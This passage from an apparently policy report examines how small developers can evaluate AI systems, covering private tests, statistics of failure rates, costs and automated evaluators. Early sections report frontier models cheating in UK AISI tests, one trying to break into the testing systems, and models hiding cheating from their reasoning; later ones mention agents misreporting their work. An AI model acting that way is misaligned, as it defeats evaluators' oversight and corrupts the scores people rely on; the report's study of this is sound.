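UK AISI does use private tests for dangerous capabilities. In many of them, an agent has to hack through a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. A small developer can't queue for these tests as it can for NIST's, because UK AISI decides which models to examine. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with access to the open internet and with some safety filters off to see how they could be misused.

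These conditions also give agents more ways to cheat. Every model tested in UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates count attempts, so they aren't comparable with CAISI's figures for successful cheating. In one task that a setup error had made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems.

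Staff at UK AISI read the transcripts before publishing capability results, and as far as they know, no undetected cheating has inflated a published score. They can't rely on asking the model, because models questioned about their cheating described it as wrong less than half the time. Models often left the cheating out of their written reasoning too. A small developer running its own hacking tests would also need someone to read the logs, even if nobody else had ever seen the questions.

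### The price of secrecy

Outsiders can't check a secret test for mistakes. The maintainers of SWE-bench publish logs from the models on their leaderboard. When users discovered that agents could find later fixes in the code history, other people could check those logs to see which results were affected. Nobody outside CAISI can do this for PortBench, its private programming test. DeepSeek can't tell from V4 Pro's weak score whether the model was tuned too closely to public tests, lacked a particular skill or was given faulty tasks.

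When a test is hidden, small developers also lose the chance to practise. A large company whose model does poorly can pay specialists to write similar questions and find the weakness. A team of ten that learns only that its model scored 74% doesn't know what to fix, or even whether the model gave wrong answers or just used the wrong format.

The questions must also stay secret for as long as the test is in use. To test a closed model, an evaluator usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers, so it needs the developer to agree not to keep them or train on them. Scores can leak information too. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of a model to a hidden test of 500 questions, on which each version should get 74%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the top-scoring version will score almost 4 points higher than that on average, just by luck. The developer can then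 choose that version and advertise its score without having seen any of the questions. Limiting the number of submissions would reduce this problem.

Keeping a test private doesn't make it relevant, either. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulated a market in which developers compete on 13 benchmarks. Making the benchmarks private and slightly changing the mix of skills they measured brought some scores closer to how well the models served customers, but consistently made the mismatch worse for three benchmarks. When the private benchmarks measured the same mix of skills as the public ones, keeping them private had no consistent effect.

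### Practice sets, replacement and hidden questions

A government could publish half of a test for practice and keep the other half for scoring, as Scale AI did with the 1,000 tasks in *MCP-Atlas*. A small developer could work on the public tasks, read every failure and then submit its model for a score on the private ones. This is probably the best compromise for small developers, provided the government divides the tasks at random and has the staff to run the private half for anyone who asks. NIST has already built part of such a system, though its three subjects are far from what most small developers need.

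Another approach is to replace the questions regularly. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes "living benchmarks", whose makers keep updating the test set. Questions written last month can't be in the training data of a model finished last year, and the old ones can become practice material. But someone has to keep writing questions, and scores from March and September may not be comparable. Using some of the same hidden questions in both rounds would help show whether the new set was harder.

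An institute that must keep its questions secret can still publish its methods. CAISI suggests releasing transcripts from a representative sample of tasks, along with the settings and the procedure for catching cheating. For example, DeepSeek could then check a tenth of PortBench for faults while the rest stayed private.

Application developers can make a held-out test without government help, because they know their own products. The bank's 200 questions are already private if it hasn't posted them anywhere and its supplier doesn't train on customers' data. But each time the employee rewords the assistant's instructions and reruns all 200, the bank tunes the assistant a little more closely to those questions. It would do better to set aside 50 at random and use them only before a release. If the assistant gets about 92% right, the standard error on 50 questions is nearly 4 points, so the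 bank would notice only a large drop. Adding new questions from real customers every few months would make the test larger and harder to tune to.

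## Can public tools stand in for an in-house safety team?

Public tools can do some of a safety team's engineering, especially running tests and scoring answers, but people still have to decide what to test and what to do about the results. An outside firm can supply much of the missing expertise, but it can't change a product or delay a release unless someone inside the company agrees.

### A safety team's work, step by step

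| Step | What a public tool supplies | What an outside assurance firm could supply | What needs authority inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what could go wrong | Lists of common risks | Experience of similar products | Saying which harms are unacceptable |
| Choose or build tests | Ready-made tests, and software for writing new ones | Tests written for the product | Releasing data and the time of staff who know the right answers |
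| Draw out the model's full ability | Agent software and adjustable budgets | Specialists who try many prompts and tools | Granting access to the model without its filters |
| Interpret the results | Scores, margins of error and logs | An independent reading | Setting the pass mark |
| Fix the model or product | A way to repeat the test afterwards | Advice on the cause | Changing the training, instructions or filters |
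| Decide on release | Suggested criteria | An opinion | Delaying, limiting or cancelling the release |
| Monitor and respond | Written advice and software for reading logs | Regular checks and investigations | Opening live data to reviewers and switching the product off |

Suppose the small bank's customer-service assistant reveals Bob's balance to Ann in 3 of 200 attempts. Inspect's log contains the three conversations, and an outside tester might trace the fault to the function that looks up accounts. Someone at the bank still has to assign an engineer to fix it and keep the assistant off the website until the fix works. If the manager responsible for the launch date can overrule that person, the bank may launch the assistant with the fault still in it, despite having paid for the test.

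A small company doesn't need a safety department. At the 15-person company with the hiring assistant, one founder could spend a few hours a week on safety and have the final say on releases. NIST's TEVV-Athlon method would help the founder turn the company's objectives into tests, but the founder has to supply the objectives.

How well outside firms can test a model also depends on the access they get. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers of frontier models now have days instead of weeks before a release, and often share a connection that limits how many requests they can send. A small company might be more accommodating, but a tester who arrives a week before launch can do little about the choice of model, which the company probably made months earlier.

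Testing capable agents also requires secure containment because, as *V³AST-Bench* (2026) points out, their actions can affect systems beyond the conversation.

### No failures in 300 trials

A perfect score can easily mislead a company that has nobody to interpret it. Suppose an assistant completes 300 independent trials without a failure. At 95% confidence, its true failure rate *p* could still be as high as the rate that gives a 5% chance of such a clean result:

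*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01, or 1%

If a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends judging risk after release by the expected number of failures, which is the failure rate multiplied by the number of requests. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit is 1%, or 1,000 failures a day at 100,000 similar requests a day. The true number could be zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the limit to ten failures a day, the company would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

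The small bank might get only 500 questions a day, so the same result would allow about five failures. The bank could probably accept five clumsy answers about opening hours, but not five leaked account balances.

All of this assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose the bank's 300 test questions are all polite and correctly spelt, but 10% of real messages are angry or garbled and the assistant fails on 20% of those. Its failure rate is then at least 2%, twice the limit the bank calculated, and testing thousands more polite questions wouldn't reveal the problem. Deliberate attacks differ even more from a random sample, because attackers repeat whatever works.

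The calculation also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If an automatic grader catches only half of them, as happened with one model in the international network's Japanese tests, the true failure rate could still be about 2% even when 300 trials show no failures.

OpenAI has unusually good evidence on how much realistic trials help. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with earlier models, had a new model write the next reply and counted how often it misbehaved. They compared these forecasts with what happened after release. When a misbehaviour's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. Forecasts based on prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before were right 54% of the time, little better than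 chance.

Even this method made some large errors. It predicted that one misbehaviour would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. OpenAI also had about 1.3 million of its own conversations to analyse, while a company launching its first product has none. Williams and colleagues found that a public collection of chats gave weaker but still useful forecasts for ChatGPT. Such a collection would probably contain few overdraft questions, so the bank would do better to use old customer emails with the personal details removed.

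Tests can miss rare failures even when the questions are realistic. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each question was to produce a harmful answer, then used the riskiest questions to predict the risk across many more. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Even within that margin, a forecast of 1% could mean a true risk anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

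A company also has to decide when it has tested enough. The Good–Turing method, a classic statistical tool, estimates the chance that the next trial will reveal a new kind of failure by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of trials. If six kinds have each appeared once in 300 trials, the chance is about 6/300, or 2%. A tester who checks this estimate repeatedly and stops as soon as it looks low enough will tend to be too optimistic. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper limit on this chance that remains valid however often the tester checks it. Software could do the arithmetic, but someone still has to judge whether two failures are of the same kind and how the test tasks differ from real use.

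### What a serious evaluation costs

For an application developer, staff time probably costs more than computing. Many pairs in Singapore's pilot spent 50 to 100 hours on one application, which would take a single engineer one to three weeks. The model fees for 200 short questions would be tiny compared with that engineer's pay.

Agents cost more to test because each task can take dozens of steps. *Risky-Bench* (2026) ran about 1,000 safety trials on each of seven agents and estimated the model fees at $50 to $500 per agent, though its token counts and prices imply about $1,050 for the most expensive. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one run of SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars with a frontier model, and a version with images can cost more than $2,200. A developer that repeats such tests after every change could spend tens of thousands of dollars before release.

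Repeating each task to measure reliability multiplies the cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a project that spent about $40,000 running nine models through nine agent tests once. Eight runs of each would cost about $320,000. But a single run can greatly overstate reliability, because an agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks in one run may succeed in all eight runs on only 25% of them.

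Tests of dangerous capabilities need the largest budgets. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that hacking attempts capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, and none cost as much as $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500 per model. A well-funded open-weight company could afford that, but the figure leaves out pay for the engineers who write the tasks and read the logs. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) puts the cost of thoroughly evaluating AI capabilities at millions of dollars a year.

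Inspect and the Engineering Playbook save engineering time, but the developer still has to pay these bills.

### How much depends on the tester

Drawing out a model's full ability, which evaluators call "elicitation", can greatly raise its scores. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's finding that, on some agent tasks, differences in elicitation changed the results much more than differences between model versions did.

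The tester's token budget matters too, and advice about it can go out of date quickly. In the international network's 2025 hacking tests, doubling the budget to 5 million tokens brought almost no extra successes. UK AISI found that models released since November 2025 could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and about 8% of its tasks were solved only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures ability by the longest hacking task, in human working time, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to 14.

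A developer that copied the 2025 settings could therefore badly underestimate a 2026 model. Even tests with the larger budgets may understate what a model can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the technical paper on the institute's work, used one simple agent design and presents its results as a lower bound.

A larger evaluation budget doesn't make up for a lack of skill, either. Hugging Face describes a web-browsing test in which one combination of model and agent software cost $1,577 and got 40% of the tasks right, while another cost $171 and got 42%. An experienced evaluator is more likely to find the cheaper combination, and might also notice a faulty test, such as the original version of an airline customer-service test in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks.

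Poor elicitation is most dangerous for makers of strong open-weight models, since attackers may try much harder than the tester did. It matters less for the bank, which mainly needs to know how its assistant behaves with the settings customers get. A large study cited in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* also found that the surrounding software had little effect on safety scores once the test format was fixed.

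### What developers say

Developers who build on other people's models complain more about lacking staff and knowledge than about lacking money and time. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues interviewed 16 of them and surveyed 86 for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025). On a five-point scale, respondents gave staff shortages and poor documentation an average of 4.26 each, gaps in technical knowledge 4.21, and a lack of money and time 4.00. These differences are small, but they suggest that free software would leave much of the problem unsolved.

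Fourteen of the 16 people interviewed said they tested for failures, but only five described studying the model's documentation or other information about its risks first. Half relied on other companies to follow good safety practices.

Research on responsible AI more broadly has similar findings. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who develop AI in companies. Practitioners praised free toolkits for saving them from building everything themselves, and use of these toolkits has grown since 2023. But more than 120 of the studies found that even people assigned to responsible AI work often lacked the expertise to do it well.

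Some of their mistakes would be hard for a beginner to spot. In one study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the data, but a model can often infer sex from other details. In another, practitioners applied every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then used selected results to argue that their model was fair. The 15-person hiring company could easily make either mistake while following the software's instructions.

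Deng and colleagues also found that start-ups struggled more than large companies to find time for this work, even when their staff thought it was important. Most of the toolkits in these studies came from companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Google and dealt with fairness or explaining a model's decisions. The findings may not apply fully to Inspect or Moonshot, though both also require users to choose tests and understand scores.

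### Can AI agents do the evaluator's job?

AI agents can now do much of the programming, so a company needs fewer evaluation engineers than it did a year or two ago. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well coding assistants could write evaluations for 20 AI agents, including a travel planner and a medical document processor. An evaluation passed if it ran on the first attempt and produced meaningful results. When an assistant using Claude Sonnet 4.5 planned the work and then wrote the code, its evaluations passed 30% of the time. When it also had written instructions, templates and current software documentation prepared by people who knew evaluation, they passed 65% of the time and took about four minutes to write.

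These models date from late 2025, and newer ones almost certainly do better. Many of the errors were also trivial. Nine of Sonnet's 14 remaining failures came from one software setting, and Zhou and colleagues estimate that fixing it would raise the pass rate to 87.5%.

Evaluations that run without errors but measure the wrong thing are more worrying. Without the extra instructions, the assistants often counted keywords instead of judging the answer. One gave a travel plan credit for containing certain verbs, so "the museum was closed" could score as well as a detailed plan for a visit. A founder who saw only the final percentage would have no reason to suspect the problem.

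The assistants' results also suggest how governments could help. Giving the assistants written expertise more than doubled their pass rate, and a public institute could publish similar instructions for agents to follow when they test a chatbot for data leaks or a hiring tool for bias. The bank's engineer could then get a reasonable first draft in an afternoon, even with no evaluation experience.

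Agents are less reliable at judging results. In *OOD-MMSafe* (2026), an automatic grader agreed with experts 86.5% of the time on a sample of 100 answers from models that interpret images and text. The grader sometimes rewarded an answer just for mentioning a danger, while the experts marked it down if the warning came at the end of a long, helpful-sounding reply.

An agent's assessment of its own work is even less reliable. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of having completed a task. Gemini's average estimate was 77%, but its success rate was 22%. *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build other agents, also documents cases where the coding agents misreported their work. A company that lets one agent write the tests, run them and summarise the results should have a person check a sample of the tests, results and summaries.

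For the bank, that person could be an experienced customer-service employee who knows the overdraft rules. The need for programming skill is falling faster than the need for someone who can recognise a wrong answer. If agents can eventually judge answers reliably too, a small firm might not need an evaluation specialist, but it would still need someone willing to postpone a launch.

### Substitute, complement or cover

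People who disagree about the value of public tools often have different ideas of what companies do with them. The three main positions lead to different predictions.

| Position | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Substitute: free tools let a company manage without safety staff | Companies with no specialists use the tools, and use them competently |
| Complement: free tools make safety staff more productive | Companies with specialists use the tools most and get more from them |
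| Cover: companies test to look responsible | Companies publish flattering results and seldom change a product |

The view that public tools can replace an in-house safety team has the least support so far. The best-documented users of Inspect are specialist evaluators and governments, and studies of other toolkits describe untrained users misreading the results. Replacement is more plausible for simple, repeated checks. For example, once someone has designed the hiring company's name test, an employee with no statistical training could run it after every update and compare the result with a written limit. Coding agents will probably make this work for more kinds of tests.

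The evidence fits the view that public tools complement an in-house safety team much better than the view that they replace one. Apollo Research already had skilled staff and a working tool when it adopted Inspect, and Poolside could repair the faults in public agent tests because its engineers understood them. Deng and colleagues cite a study in which fairness testing became a habit for some developers, especially where their employers supported them in learning the tools. But companies that employ specialists may care more about safety, and they might have tested just as much without free software. The evidence also doesn't show whether free tools lead companies to hire more safety staff.

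Some companies do seem to use testing to look responsible. The review describes practitioners who feared that their work was becoming a box-ticking exercise, and companies that adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) interprets some red-teaming by AI companies as "security theater", which reassures the public without finding every serious problem. In a survey of product managers in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), 42.6% had taken training in responsible AI, but only 14.2% had done red-teaming or similar adversarial tests. The gap could mean that companies prefer activities that can't delay a product, but training is also cheaper, and product managers may leave red-teaming to engineers.

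The view that companies use safety testing as cover fits open-weight developers less well. A company that wanted to look responsible would publish its good scores, but SemiAnalysis found safety results for only 3.6% of the Chinese models it examined. That suggests neglect or private testing more than public relations. Z.ai's decision to delay GLM-5.3 is also some evidence that such companies sometimes act on what they find, although the safeguards it added were weak.

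A trial could test the three positions. A government could give the same free tools to 100 small companies, pay for a part-time evaluator at half of them, and count the faults each company fixed over six months. If the tools are a substitute, both groups should fix about the same number. If they are a complement, the companies with an evaluator should fix more. If they are mostly cover, both groups would produce many reports but fix few faults.
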